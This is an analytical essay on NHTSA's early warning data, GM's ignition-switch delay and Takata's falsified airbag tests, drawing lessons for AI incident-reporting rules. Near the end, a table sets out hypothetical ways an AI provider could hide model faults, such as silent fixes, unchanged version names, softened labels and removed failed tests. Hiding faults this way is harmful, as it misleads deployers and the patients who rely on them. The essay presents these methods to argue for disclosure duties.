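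Manufacturers had been sending NHTSA early warning reports since 2003, and thousands of those reports concerned these cars. The Secretary of Transportation asked the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General to find out what NHTSA had known. Its 2015 report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, covers NHTSA's conduct, not whether GM disclosed everything it should have.

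The early warning data revealed a symptom early. In March 2007, almost seven years before the recall, an NHTSA analyst noticed that airbags were failing to deploy in the Chevrolet Cobalt and referred the trend for further study. But the defects office never connected these failures to the ignition switch. Its staff told the auditors they had not discussed the switch defect before GM announced the recall.

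### One defect under many names

From 2003 to 2013 GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the vehicles it later recalled. About 90 of the death and injury reports involved at least one death. Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA also received 9,266 complaints about the same vehicles from the public. These totals cover every sort of problem, so only some of the reports concerned the switch, but several described the defect exactly:

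| NHTSA received it | What it described | Category | Who chose the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | Saturn Ion engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch | NHTSA's contractors |
| March 2005 | Cobalt stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling | GM |
| February 2007 | Service bulletin on keys turning by accident and cutting electrical systems | Steering | GM |
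| May 2007 | Pontiac Solstice switched off several times when the driver's knee hit the key ring | Electrical | GM |
| June 2007 (supporting documents) | Fatal Cobalt crash in which the airbags did not deploy | None of the listed components | GM |

Anyone counting reports by category would have seen one more report each for engine, steering and headlight problems. Even the right category, "electrical system", would have helped only a little, because it is so broad.

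Deployers reporting AI incidents would probably have the same trouble. One clinic could log the missing "not" from the earlier example as a transcription error, another as a hallucination and a third as a medication error. A count of any one category would miss most of the cases.

Some people outside NHTSA worked out the cause. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent the agency a copy of a letter to GM. The car had switched off three times while moving, and the dealer's service manager had reproduced the fault with his knee. The owner told GM that the ignition switch was "poorly installed" and called the problem a recall issue.

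In February 2007 a Wisconsin State Patrol trooper reported on a crash in which a 2005 Cobalt hit some trees and its airbags did not deploy. The report concluded that the key had probably turned to "accessory" and that this had disabled the airbags. It also cited five complaints on NHTSA's website about 2005 Cobalt ignition switches, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain.

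GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, and neither noted the trooper's finding about the switch. One did note that the car's data recorder showed the switch in the "accessory" position, but blamed the airbag failure on the long delay between the first and last impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators had examined the same accident and listed the switch as a possible cause. They told the auditors they had submitted their report in April 2007, but the defects office never reviewed it.

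The trooper found the pattern without statistics, by searching for similar events. The search was possible because NHTSA publishes drivers' complaints, but it could not have found the field reports in which GM's own employees described the same thing, because those are confidential. This is one success chosen with hindsight, and police presumably blame the wrong part in some reports. It is still decent evidence that an outsider with a single incident can find a pattern the regulator has missed, if the descriptions are searchable. A deployer with one bad summary could do the same if it could read other deployers' reports.

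### How NHTSA dropped the question

In September 2007, an NHTSA employee who screened complaints for possible defects proposed an investigation of front airbags in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel of managers and staff rejected the proposal in November and did not record why. Attendees later said the panel thought the airbags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An airbag investigator had also argued that the two models drew complaints at about the same rate as similar cars.

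A senior official who had missed the meeting wrote that the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on". NHTSA told the screener to keep watching for new cases, but the screener left the agency in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 another screener considered reviving the proposal but decided against it because the complaint rate was falling.

NHTSA dropped the question twice, both times partly because of complaint rates. In 2011 its analysts compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for complaints, but fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries in the early warning reports. Strong sales don't explain the gap, because they would have pushed up its complaints too. In this comparison, deaths and injuries were a much clearer signal than complaints, but NHTSA still opened no investigation.

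### Which failures were GM's and which were NHTSA's

GM's clearest reporting fault, apart from what its own staff knew about the switch, was in how it reported the fatal Wisconsin crash. The regulation requires a manufacturer to name every component that allegedly contributed to a death. The manufacturer can code a claim from the information in it on arrival, but if it named no component at first and later learns of one, it has to send a correction. The trooper identified both the switch and the airbags in the crash report.

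GM's other inconsistent codes are easier to excuse, because NHTSA had given manufacturers very little help in choosing codes. At the time, its rules had 24 broad codes for vehicles, while NHTSA estimated that an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. A fault in an airbag part inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or the electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA's analysts left the choice to them. Staff told the DOT Office of Inspector General that more detailed guidance would require a new regulation. NHTSA's investigative chiefs considered the resulting counts of little use.

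NHTSA also did little to check what it received. It had the power to inspect manufacturers' records, but officials said they had never used it to check early warning reports. The director of the defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". Staff could also request the documents behind a count. They did so an average of 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009 but only 4 times a year from 2010 to 2014, a drop they blamed on a heavier workload.

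According to the same staff, manufacturers routinely put incidents in the wrong category. Some avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead, so that the incident wouldn't count as a fire. This is worse than choosing the wrong category, because it also hides the report from anyone who searches the text for fires. An AI provider could similarly describe a model that invents drug doses as having "reduced consistency".

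GM and NHTSA both contributed to one failure. In the second quarter of 2012, GM began saving most of its documents as .docx files, which were not on NHTSA's list of accepted formats. NHTSA's screening program could not read them, and nobody noticed until after the recall. The auditors found 13 field reports from 2012 and 2013 that GM had filed under airbags and that may have involved the switch. NHTSA's staff had read one of them before the recall. The agency would have found the problem within a quarter if it had compared the number of reports it received with the number its program processed.

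Public complaints got a very quick first look. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 per working day, and one employee screened them all in roughly half of each day. That allows about 44 seconds per complaint over four hours. This employee usually passed on about 10% for closer review. From the start of 2013, when reviewers first had to note their reasons, until the switch recall, the figure for the recalled vehicles was 3% (27 of 926). Eleven of those 27 complaints alleged that front airbags hadn't deployed. Reviewers pursued none of the 11, giving reasons such as "no actionable trend indicated" and "minimal hazard". Three of the screeners who handled airbag incidents had no training in airbags.

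In its reply to the audit, NHTSA pointed to its workload. Over a decade, its eight screeners, four early warning analysts and 16 investigators had received about 1.6 million records and carried out 1,060 investigations, which led to 1,889 recalls. The agency accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations.

GM's poor coding made the switch defect harder to find in the counts, but better coding probably would not have changed the outcome in 2007. By the end of that year NHTSA had the trooper's report, the recorder data, its own investigators' report and a staff member's proposal to investigate, but nobody who understood airbags was required to read all four together.

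### Test scores with nothing to compare them to

NHTSA ran four statistical tests on the counts and used a fifth program to pick out field reports worth reading. One test checked for trends over time. Another used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far one set of figures lies from the typical set, allowing for figures that tend to rise and fall together. The outside statisticians the auditors consulted approved of using several tests, but objected that NHTSA did not consistently establish a base case, a description of what the scores would look like if no vehicle had a defect.

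A high score means very little by itself, because something always ranks first. Suppose a test combines four kinds of count, and the counts follow a bell curve when nothing is wrong. The squared Mahalanobis distance then exceeds 20 by chance about once in 2,000 times (it follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom). Among 22 vehicles, a score above 20 would be very suspicious, since at least one would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the manufacturer with ten models from the earlier example has 2,500 combinations of model, year and component to test, and at least one of them would exceed 20 by chance about 71% of the time. An analyst who didn't know this might investigate a defect that doesn't exist, or learn to ignore high scores altogether.

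NHTSA seldom checked whether its tests worked. A standard check is whether a problem found in one part of the data also appears in the rest. The agency had done this for only one of the four tests, when it introduced that test. Staff who interpreted the scores told the auditors they had no background in statistics. One test gave different results when staff reran it on the same data. Its developer said this should not happen, but managers had not considered it a problem.

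Fixing the statistics proved harder than the audit implied. In a follow-up letter to the Senate, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that NHTSA had concluded it could not develop criteria for significant scores from the existing data. This is plausible, because if each manufacturer sorts the same faults differently, one manufacturer's normal figures are little help in judging what is normal for another.

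The counts also rise for reasons other than an increase in failures. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) gives the example of a service campaign, in which a manufacturer invites owners to have a part replaced whether or not it has failed. Dealers then file many warranty claims at once, which frequently triggers NHTSA's alert for unusual trends and can obscure real failures. An AI provider that asked its customers to look for a particular error would cause a similar jump in reports.

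### Honda's missing claims

Statistical analysis can't detect defects from claims that manufacturers don't report. In October 2014 Honda told NHTSA that it had left out many death and injury claims. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) put the total at 1,729 between 2003 and 2014, almost the entire time the reporting system had existed.

Honda's explanations for the missing claims appear in NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which both sides signed in December 2014. Staff had failed to enter the arrival dates of some claims, so the reporting software skipped them. Coding problems in the software had dropped others. Honda had also interpreted "notice received by a manufacturer" in a way that conveniently excluded certain documents from third parties. The order records Honda's admission of "systemic failures" in its databases but makes no finding that anyone left the claims out on purpose.

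NHTSA could have caught this sooner. The 2015 audit describes what is evidently the same case without naming Honda. In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees noticed that the deaths and injuries reported in connection with an airbag recall did not match the company's early warning reports. They called to ask why but never got a full explanation, and NHTSA took no enforcement action for more than two and a half years. Still, they had found an omission by comparing two sets of reports from the same company, which neither set would have revealed alone. A regulator could likewise compare an AI provider's reports with those its deployers file.

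Honda paid two $35 million penalties, one for not reporting the death and injury claims and one for leaving out certain warranty claims and customer satisfaction campaigns. Each was the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. The first comes to about $20,000 per unreported claim, a small sum for a company of Honda's size. At the time, the administration was asking Congress to raise the limit to $300 million.

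The order's other terms may have mattered more than the money:

- Honda had 60 days to supply the missing death and injury reports, and 180 days for the missing warranty and campaign data.
- It had to write down its reporting procedures, revise them if NHTSA reasonably required it, and train staff every year.
- Outside auditors had to examine its reporting twice, once after it had supplied the missing data and again a year after the order.
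- The audit reports had to be public, and Honda could not withhold any part as legally privileged or commercially confidential.

Honda also had 30 days to identify any unreported incident in which a front airbag inflator had ruptured. NHTSA was already investigating such ruptures, so the gaps in Honda's reports could have affected that investigation. *ODI Resume* (2016), NHTSA's closing summary, lists Honda's completion of its obligations as a reason for closing the case in April 2016.

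Other omissions were simpler and cost less. Ferrari paid $3.5 million in 2014 for failing to submit early warning reports. A large maker of recreational vehicles didn't report deaths, injuries or other required data for over ten years, and blamed internal miscommunication and a software failure. According to the 2015 audit, NHTSA discovered this in November 2004 but didn't open an investigation until September 2014.

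### Counts or records

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to study how useful the early warning data were. In its 2023 study, NHTSA concluded that incident-level records were the most likely to show early signs of a defect. It listed death and injury claims, property damage claims, copies of field reports, foreign recalls and manufacturers' messages as the most effective parts of the system. It found that counts of consumer complaints and field reports were the least effective, and expensive to prepare.

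An investigator who reads in a record that a knee hit the key ring can search for "knee" in every other record, whatever its category, and can contact the owner. A count of 14 steering claims contains no text to search, and NHTSA has to ask the manufacturer for the documents behind it.

The study proposed 24 changes. Several would replace counts with records or make reporting more frequent, while others deal with matters such as component codes, production figures and the age of the vehicles covered. These are the main ones:

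| Information | Rule in 2023 | NHTSA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury claims | A short record each, quarterly | A fuller record with a description and severity, monthly |
| Property damage claims | Counts, quarterly | A record each, monthly |
| Field reports | Counts of all and copies of some, quarterly | Searchable data, including dealers' reports, monthly |
| Consumer complaints | Counts, quarterly | Possibly counts on request only |
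| Warranty claims | Counts, quarterly | Still quarterly counts, without service campaigns |
| Safety problems under internal review | Nothing | A list every two months |
| Remote software updates | No specific rule | Clear rules on which to report |
| Age of vehicles covered | 10 model years | 15 model years |

The study's conclusions are firmer than its evidence justifies. NHTSA reviewed its rules and earlier evaluations and spoke to manufacturers, but gave no figures for how many recalls each kind of data helped start. It left for future work which sources most often give the first sign of a defect. The switch case supports the study's view of records, but also shows that records don't help if nobody reads them properly. Even in 2021, NHTSA sought further documents on every fatal incident but only 18% of the injury incidents.

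There is also a case for keeping some counts. NHTSA calculated that, for problems that hadn't yet led to a claim, even its expanded records would cover less than 10% of the data available to manufacturers. Nearly all the rest is warranty claims and consumer complaints, which is presumably why the agency wanted to keep the warranty counts. With only detailed records of a small share of events, a regulator would know very little about how common those events were.

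Manufacturers disliked many of the proposals. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued in a February 2024 letter to NHTSA that more information is not better information, because useful reports get lost among useless ones and somebody with the right expertise has to analyse them all (Auto Innovators, 2024). In detailed comments attached to the letter, it complained that the study never discussed how NHTSA analyses its existing data or could do so better. Its position was, in effect, that the agency should improve its own analysis before asking for more data.

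This point was fair after the 2015 audit, but it goes too far. The study describes how NHTSA scores problems by severity and frequency, and how carmakers use machine learning to sort large sets of reports, but it doesn't assess how well NHTSA scores problems or sorts reports. Manufacturers also can't expect good analysis of data they have coded inconsistently.

Some of the specific objections are stronger. Auto Innovators counted about 45,000 property damage claims among its members between 2018 and 2022. In that period, all manufacturers together filed about 45,600 death and injury reports, so the change would roughly double the number of claims that need individual records. The definition of property damage is also so broad that it could cover a driveway stained by an oil leak.

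The association objected most strongly to the list of problems under internal review. NHTSA's sample form has 21 fields, including the cause and the number of vehicles affected, and a manufacturer often doesn't know either until the investigation is over. The engineers trying to find the cause would also have to keep the form up to date. It is also hard to say when an investigation begins, since a worry about a part may last ten minutes or two years. In 2001, NHTSA considered requiring reports on internal investigations but dropped the idea after manufacturers raised the same difficulty. They also warned that the rule would discourage companies from investigating.

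Of the 24 proposals, this is the most interesting for AI, because a provider often suspects a fault long before it can prove one. NHTSA tried such lists in its 2020 settlements with Hyundai, Kia and Daimler Trucks, but it agreed the form and scope with each company separately. A law could avoid much of the trouble by requiring only a few fields at first, such as the model version, the suspected problem and the date somebody first raised it.

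Searching free text is also much easier now than when NHTSA designed its system. Language models could read all of the roughly 106,000 field reports it receives each year and group those that describe the same event in different words. This weakens the old argument for counts, which was partly that nobody could read so many reports. The models couldn't recover claims that a company never filed, and somebody would still have to notice if they skipped a file.

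### What had changed by late 2026

NHTSA improved its own procedures fairly quickly. It had promised to carry out all 17 recommendations by June 2016, and by November of that year the DOT Office of Inspector General had accepted 12 as complete. NHTSA gave manufacturers a template for field reports and began comparing early warning reports with other safety data every quarter. Investigators now have six weeks to decide on a proposal, after which it goes to the panel automatically. When a screener leaves, a manager now has to reassign any problem the screener was watching, which had not happened with the Cobalt in 2008.

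The five unfinished recommendations included the hardest ones, on the quality of the data and the meaning of the test scores. NHTSA said in 2025 that the Inspector General had closed all of them by 17 October 2024, more than eight years after the original deadline. Closing them doesn't show that NHTSA found a reliable way to tell a significant score from chance, because the Inspector General had already acknowledged in 2016 that this might not be feasible. The quarterly comparisons also apparently missed the trailer manufacturer whose lapse Eric Hein pointed out.

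The reporting rules have changed much less. None of the 24 proposals appears to have become a binding rule by late 2026, and NHTSA's calendar for that year still has manufacturers reporting quarterly. When the agency asked in February 2025 to renew the whole collection unchanged, the manufacturers objected. Auto Innovators (2025) agreed with NHTSA that the counts were the least useful part of the system and asked it to stop collecting them. The letter went further than NHTSA had, saying that the counts had no practical use and including warranty claims among those to drop, though NHTSA had wanted to keep them.

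So the regulator and the industry both think that counts of complaints and field reports are barely worth collecting, but manufacturers still have to send them. Ending that requirement takes a new regulation, and NHTSA is slow to write those even when Congress orders it to. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that by 2022 the agency had finished only six of 22 rules ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six of them late. Its staff then fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. An AI law that fixed its reporting categories in a regulation could end up requiring data of little use much sooner, because models change faster than cars. Its drafters could let the regulator revise the form by a simpler procedure, or make each category expire after a few years unless the regulator shows it has used the data.

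## How were the ignition-switch and airbag defects concealed?

NHTSA had enough clues to find GM's ignition-switch defect, but GM knew far more than it reported. The most detailed account is a deferred prosecution agreement from September 2015, in which federal prosecutors suspended criminal charges for three years and GM admitted to a statement of facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes the whole agreement. GM went through bankruptcy in 2009, and in the agreement it admits what the old company did without accepting legal responsibility for it.

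The other main account comes from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on whether anyone hid the defect. Neither is fully independent, because GM's lawyers, including Valukas, negotiated the agreement with the prosecutors.

### A switch that GM did not consider dangerous

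GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from "run" to "accessory", roughly the twist from a 300-gram weight on the end of a five-centimetre lever. The supplier tested the switch in 2001 and early 2002 and repeatedly scored it "Not OK". It warned that a stronger switch could strain other parts, cost more and cause delay. The GM engineer in charge of the switch wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM began selling the Saturn Ion with this switch in 2002 and later put it in the Cobalt.

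The engineer knowingly approved a part that failed GM's own specification, but the agreement doesn't show that he knew it could disable the airbags. It is also unclear who chose the weaker design. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) says the supplier, Delphi, had designed two versions in 2001, one with a short plunger (the spring-loaded pin that holds the switch in place) and one with a long plunger. It adds that Valukas interviewed nobody about the choice of the short one. The file approving the switch for production might have shown who made that choice. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing, Valukas never found the file at GM, and Delphi said it had no copy.

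Drivers complained of stalling almost as soon as the cars went on sale. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries over five years. It closed the first inquiry in March 2005 without changing anything, because no solution was "an acceptable business case". GM also rejected a change to the head of the key that would have prevented many of the stalls for less than a dollar a car, or under $2 million for two million cars. That is less than half of what GM later paid to settle one lawsuit.

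The engineers weighed the cost this way because they had classified stalling as a customer convenience issue. They thought drivers could still steer a stalled car, even without power steering. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, says that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags. Other GM employees had understood this by 2001. The evidence about 2005 therefore better supports the view that knowledge of the airbag problem was scattered within GM than the view that it was concealed.

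GM had less excuse for misjudging the stalling itself. During the first inquiry, a manager on the Cobalt told colleagues that a sudden loss of power steering and power brakes could be a safety problem, and that GM should fix it whatever the cost. The Center for Auto Safety cites a 1976 case that GM lost, in which a judge called a car that stops running on the road an obvious hazard. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect in its own right. The ignition switch caused the same loss, among other failures, but GM did not recall cars for it until almost four years later.

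### A bulletin without the word "stall"

GM's first message about the switch, a notice in February 2005, was accurate, but GM sent it to dealers and not to owners. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014), the notice explained the low torque, warned of a possible "stall" and advised taking unnecessary items off the key chain.

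In June 2005 two of GM's safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM then acknowledged publicly that this could happen "in rare cases", but told a newspaper it did not consider this a safety issue. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* mocked the company for denying that an accidental engine shut-off was dangerous. The defect had therefore been publicly reported almost nine years before the recall.

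Later that year GM replaced the February notice with a formal service bulletin. In it, GM told dealers to give a key insert to customers who complained. The insert made it harder for a heavy key ring to turn the switch. The bulletin covered more models than the notice, but it did not contain the word "stall", so a dealer who searched for that word would not find the bulletin.

GM admitted this was deliberate. The senior manager who controlled the wording knew customers would naturally say "stalling", but he left the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. GM had recently been trying to persuade the agency that stalling was not necessarily a safety defect. NHTSA agreed in principle but remained sensitive to the subject. He may have sincerely believed the switch was safe, but he was hiding the description from the agency responsible for checking whether it was.

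About 430 customers received the insert between 2005 and 2014, roughly one for every 5,000 cars recalled by March 2014. Owners generally had to complain to a dealer to get one, so those who hadn't yet had the problem were unlikely to receive it.

### A new switch under the old part number

In April 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch with a longer plunger for new cars. He kept the old part number, contrary to GM's normal practice. Nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them, and GM did nothing about the cars already on the road.

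The engineer deliberately kept the old part number for the new switch, but his motive is uncertain. GM documented the change internally, and some other engineers knew about it, which is odd if he wanted to keep it secret. The people investigating the airbags did not know. Valukas told the Senate that the unchanged number concealed the new switch and confused investigators for years, because cars with apparently identical switches had very different accident records.

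The unannounced repair may also have made the defect look less serious from outside GM. NHTSA's screeners judged problems partly by their complaint rates, and each new Cobalt with the stronger switch would have lowered the rate by adding a car that was unlikely to draw a complaint.

When investigators asked the engineer in 2012 whether the switch had changed, he said no. The change came to light through a lawsuit over a woman's death in Georgia. In April 2013 her family's lawyer showed the engineer X-rays of an old and a new switch with plainly different plungers. He still denied knowing of any change. The next day he took apart two switches himself and realised that he must have approved the new design. By his own account, he told his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to let the legal department handle it.

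### What GM's lawyers knew

GM investigated the stalling and the airbags separately. In 2007, after NHTSA asked about airbags that had not deployed, GM had an airbag engineer keep a list of such crashes in Cobalts, working mainly with GM's lawyers. In several of these crashes, the car's data recorder showed the key at "accessory" or "off". The complaints about knees and key rings were in other GM databases. Valukas told the House committee that little happened beyond collecting cases until 2009. The evidence for this period points mainly to scattered information at GM, as it does at NHTSA.

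By early 2011 an engineer had told GM's legal staff that the airbags in a fatal Tennessee crash had failed because the ignition switch was off, though nobody had yet traced this to the weak plunger. GM, which risked punitive damages, settled the case three months later. But in July 2011 members of the legal department took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the safety investigators because they thought the problem was getting too little attention, which is evidence that they weren't trying to hide the defect.

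The investigation then made little progress until March 2012, when a group of engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop and measured the force needed to turn the key in several cars. An electrical engineer then searched GM's records, found the complaints and the 2005 bulletin that the company had held for years, and told his boss the next day that the switch was probably to blame.

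GM settled the Georgia case for $5 million in August 2013. Its outside lawyers had warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective and might hear that GM had done essentially nothing for nine years. The agreement doesn't describe this settlement or the Tennessee one as confidential. Valukas testified that he found no evidence that GM's lawyers settled cases to hide the defect or prevent a recall, although none of the victims' lawyers he contacted had replied. Settling kept the evidence from a jury, but it isn't clear that GM settled for that reason.

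### Twenty months without a report

A second, more careful set of measurements in May 2012 confirmed that most of the older switches were too weak. By then some GM employees, including the safety director and a senior lawyer, knew that the switch could disable the airbags. GM was required to report a safety defect within five working days but took about 20 months.

GM admitted that this was concealment. Some of its staff kept the matter "offline", outside the normal recall process, while they worked out an affordable repair, secured enough parts and prepared answers for NHTSA and the press. They also wanted to explain why newer cars were unaffected, which was harder because the part number had not changed. In October 2012 GM described its recall process to NHTSA as methodical and efficient, without mentioning that it was bypassing that process for the switch. The decision on the switch took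 87 days, although GM had told NHTSA in November 2013, two days after the switch entered the process, that such decisions had taken an average of 13 days in 2012.

In the meantime, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the weak switch under a GM certificate that the ignition system had passed inspection. The fifteenth death that GM acknowledges also occurred in this period. The compensation fund, which set its own criteria, counted 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). GM's count covers deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the front airbags from deploying, so it could leave out deaths in crashes caused by the stall itself.

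GM's committee structure made the delay easier. Three vice presidents had to vote for a recall, and no other employee was authorised to report a safety defect without their decision. They voted on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA five working days later, on 7 February. That was on time counting from the vote, but 20 months late counting from when GM's staff identified the defect. If an AI law counts the deadline from when the provider "determines" that a fault exists, a provider could likewise delay the notice by keeping the fault off a committee's agenda.

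Valukas told the House committee he had found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld what they considered safety information about the Cobalt. That reasonably describes most of the engineers in 2005, but it doesn't fit the admitted facts for 2012 and 2013, when people who knew about the danger kept it out of the recall process. The Center for Auto Safety's criticism of his conclusion about intent has some merit, but calling his report a "whitewash" goes too far, since it exposed the secret redesign and led to 15 employees losing their jobs.

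GM's regulatory settlement included a $35 million fine, which was then the legal maximum but less than 1% of GM's 2013 profit of just under $4 billion (NHTSA, 2014). The 2015 agreement cost it another $900 million. Congress had attached no criminal penalty to missing the reporting deadline, so prosecutors had to rely on general laws against fraud and against concealing facts from the government. GM also had to pay for an independent monitor. Among other things, the monitor checked whether GM corrected old safety assurances and whether it passed allegations from lawsuits to the people who decide on recalls, and both checks would also suit an AI provider.

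### Takata's false test results

GM concealed a defect in its own cars. Takata, a Japanese supplier of airbags, concealed one from the car companies that bought its parts.

An inflator is a metal canister of chemical propellant that burns to fill the airbag. Unlike most of its competitors, Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, moisture slowly changes the structure of this chemical so that it burns too quickly. The pressure can then burst the canister and send pieces of metal into the car. An inflator could work well for years and become dangerous later.

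Some of Takata's own tests showed problems much earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion for hiding air* (2017) describes an indictment of three Takata executives, who allegedly altered reports from about 2000 to hide tests in which inflators ruptured or missed their specifications. They called removing or altering bad results "XX-ing" the data. In a June 2005 email, one of them allegedly wrote that they had no choice but to manipulate test data.

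Those are charges against individuals, but Takata itself admitted the main facts when it pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice says Takata gave car manufacturers false test data from 2000 to 2015, even after inflators had begun to rupture on the road and kill people. DW's *Takata pleads guilty in airbag scandal* (2017) reports that senior executives learned about the falsified reports in 2009 but did not discipline the employees responsible until 2015. Takata's leaders could therefore have corrected the record from 2009 at the latest, and scattered information cannot explain why they didn't.

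Takata misled NHTSA as well. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015) lists evidence that Takata reported the defects behind six recalls too late and several times gave the agency selective, incomplete or inaccurate information. In a settlement that November, Takata admitted that it knew of a defect but did not issue a timely recall. The U.S. Department of Transportation imposed a $200 million penalty and linked the airbag ruptures to seven deaths and nearly 100 injuries in the United States up to that point.

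The plea cost Takata another $1 billion. It paid a $25 million fine, set aside $125 million for people the inflators had injured, and owed $850 million to its customers, the car manufacturers it had deceived, for their recall costs.

### From one supplier to 67 million inflators

Fortune's *Why Takata Could Benefit From Pleading Guilty In Air Bag Defect Investigation* (2017) names 11 manufacturers that used the inflators, including Honda, Toyota, Ford, BMW and GM. By then the ruptures had killed at least 16 people worldwide. A month later, Fortune (2017) reported that all but one of the deaths had happened in Hondas. Most of the other manufacturers had no deaths in their own vehicles to learn from, though they had bought the same kind of inflator.

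The first recall of Takata airbags, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 Hondas. Takata blamed a production error in certain batches of propellant, so Honda recalled only the cars with inflators from those batches. Honda had to widen the recall several times in the next few years. Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and BMW began recalling cars in 2013. In 2014, several manufacturers limited their recalls to hot, humid places such as Florida.

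A narrow recall is reasonable if the defect comes from a bad batch, because cars with inflators from other batches aren't affected. But if the propellant deteriorates with age and moisture, an inflator from a good batch may become dangerous a few years later. Takata had the test results that could have challenged its explanation, but it chose which results its customers saw.

In May 2015 Takata filed four much broader defect reports. Under the settlement that November, Takata had to recall all its remaining ammonium nitrate inflators on a fixed schedule unless it could prove that they were safe or show why they were prone to rupture. This meant NHTSA no longer had to establish which batches were defective. Later expansions brought the total to about 67 million inflators in the United States. NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2015), which took effect on the same day as the settlement,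 began to coordinate the repairs.

Sources disagree about how much the car manufacturers knew. The plea agreement treats them as victims who would have acted on the true data, for example by insisting that Takata fix the inflators before they went into cars. Safety Research & Strategies (2017) ridicules the idea that manufacturers knew nothing about Takata's quality problems until 2015. Kevin Dean, a lawyer for some of the injured, complained to the court that the agreement was misleading and could help manufacturers avoid liability. Dean was suing some of the manufacturers, so he had an interest in showing that they knew.

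Both sides may be partly right. Honda must have known by 2008 that some inflators were rupturing, since it was recalling cars for that reason, and the other manufacturers could read about its recalls. The recalls should have prompted hard questions about their own inflators, but they don't prove that any of the manufacturers knew Takata was falsifying its tests.

### How an AI provider could do the same

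Each of these methods has a plausible equivalent in AI. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical and mostly use the model that sometimes drops the word "not" from clinical notes:

| Method | Vehicle case | How an AI provider could do it |
|---|---|---|
| An unannounced fix | GM's stronger switch in 2006 | Correct the model without telling clinics, which then never check their old notes |
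| An unchanged identifier | The old part number on the new switch | Change how the model behaves but keep its version name, so that clinics can't tell which notes to check |
| A milder label | A bulletin without "stall" | Announce "more natural phrasing in summaries" |
| A confidential settlement | GM's settlements, though not known to be confidential | Pay the injured patient's clinic and forbid it to discuss the case |
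| False test results | Takata's "XX-ing" | Remove failed tests from the safety report that customers see |
| Treating each case as isolated | Takata's bad batches | Tell each clinic that its own prompt or microphone is to blame |

The unannounced fix and the unchanged identifier would be the easiest methods for an AI provider to use, because providers often change their systems without saying so. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic in April 2025. The 2026 changes to Claude Code affected its behavior, but the underlying model kept its name. Neither company was hiding a known fault, and both later published detailed explanations. But customers who are used to unexplained changes are unlikely to notice when a provider leaves one unexplained on purpose.

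The last method is also hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. A deployer's prompt is often to blame, and a support employee who deals with one customer at a time may never see the pattern. Blaming the prompt becomes concealment when someone at the provider has seen the pattern and lets the employee keep giving that answer.

An AI provider could also conceal a change more easily than GM could. The family's lawyer in Georgia could obtain an old switch and a new one and X-ray them. A clinic that uses a model through an API cannot examine last March's version unless the provider has kept it and allows access. Without the old version, outsiders would have to take the provider's word that nothing relevant had changed.

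### Would a duty to tell every customer have helped?

Both companies broke the disclosure duty they already had, so it is fair to doubt that another duty would have changed much.

By February 2005, GM had written an accurate warning that advised owners to remove heavy items from their key rings. A duty to send that warning to every owner could have prevented some of the crashes, since owners could have followed the advice immediately and easily. But the duty would have had to cover known malfunctions. GM had persuaded itself that the switch was not a safety defect, so a duty limited to safety defects would not have required GM to send a letter in 2005.

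Telling every owner would also have made it easier to fill the gaps in GM's knowledge. In 2007, a Wisconsin trooper connected the ignition switch to an airbag failure using a handful of public complaints. If every owner had received a letter, more police officers, mechanics and lawyers could have made the same connection, perhaps before GM's engineers did.

A duty to announce changes would have had a good chance of working in April 2006. Some other engineers knew about the new switch, so the company could have complied even if the engineer in charge said nothing. Investigators would have learned from an announcement which cars had the weak switch, and GM would have lost one of its later reasons for delay. The announcement would also have raised the question of what GM planned to do about the older cars.

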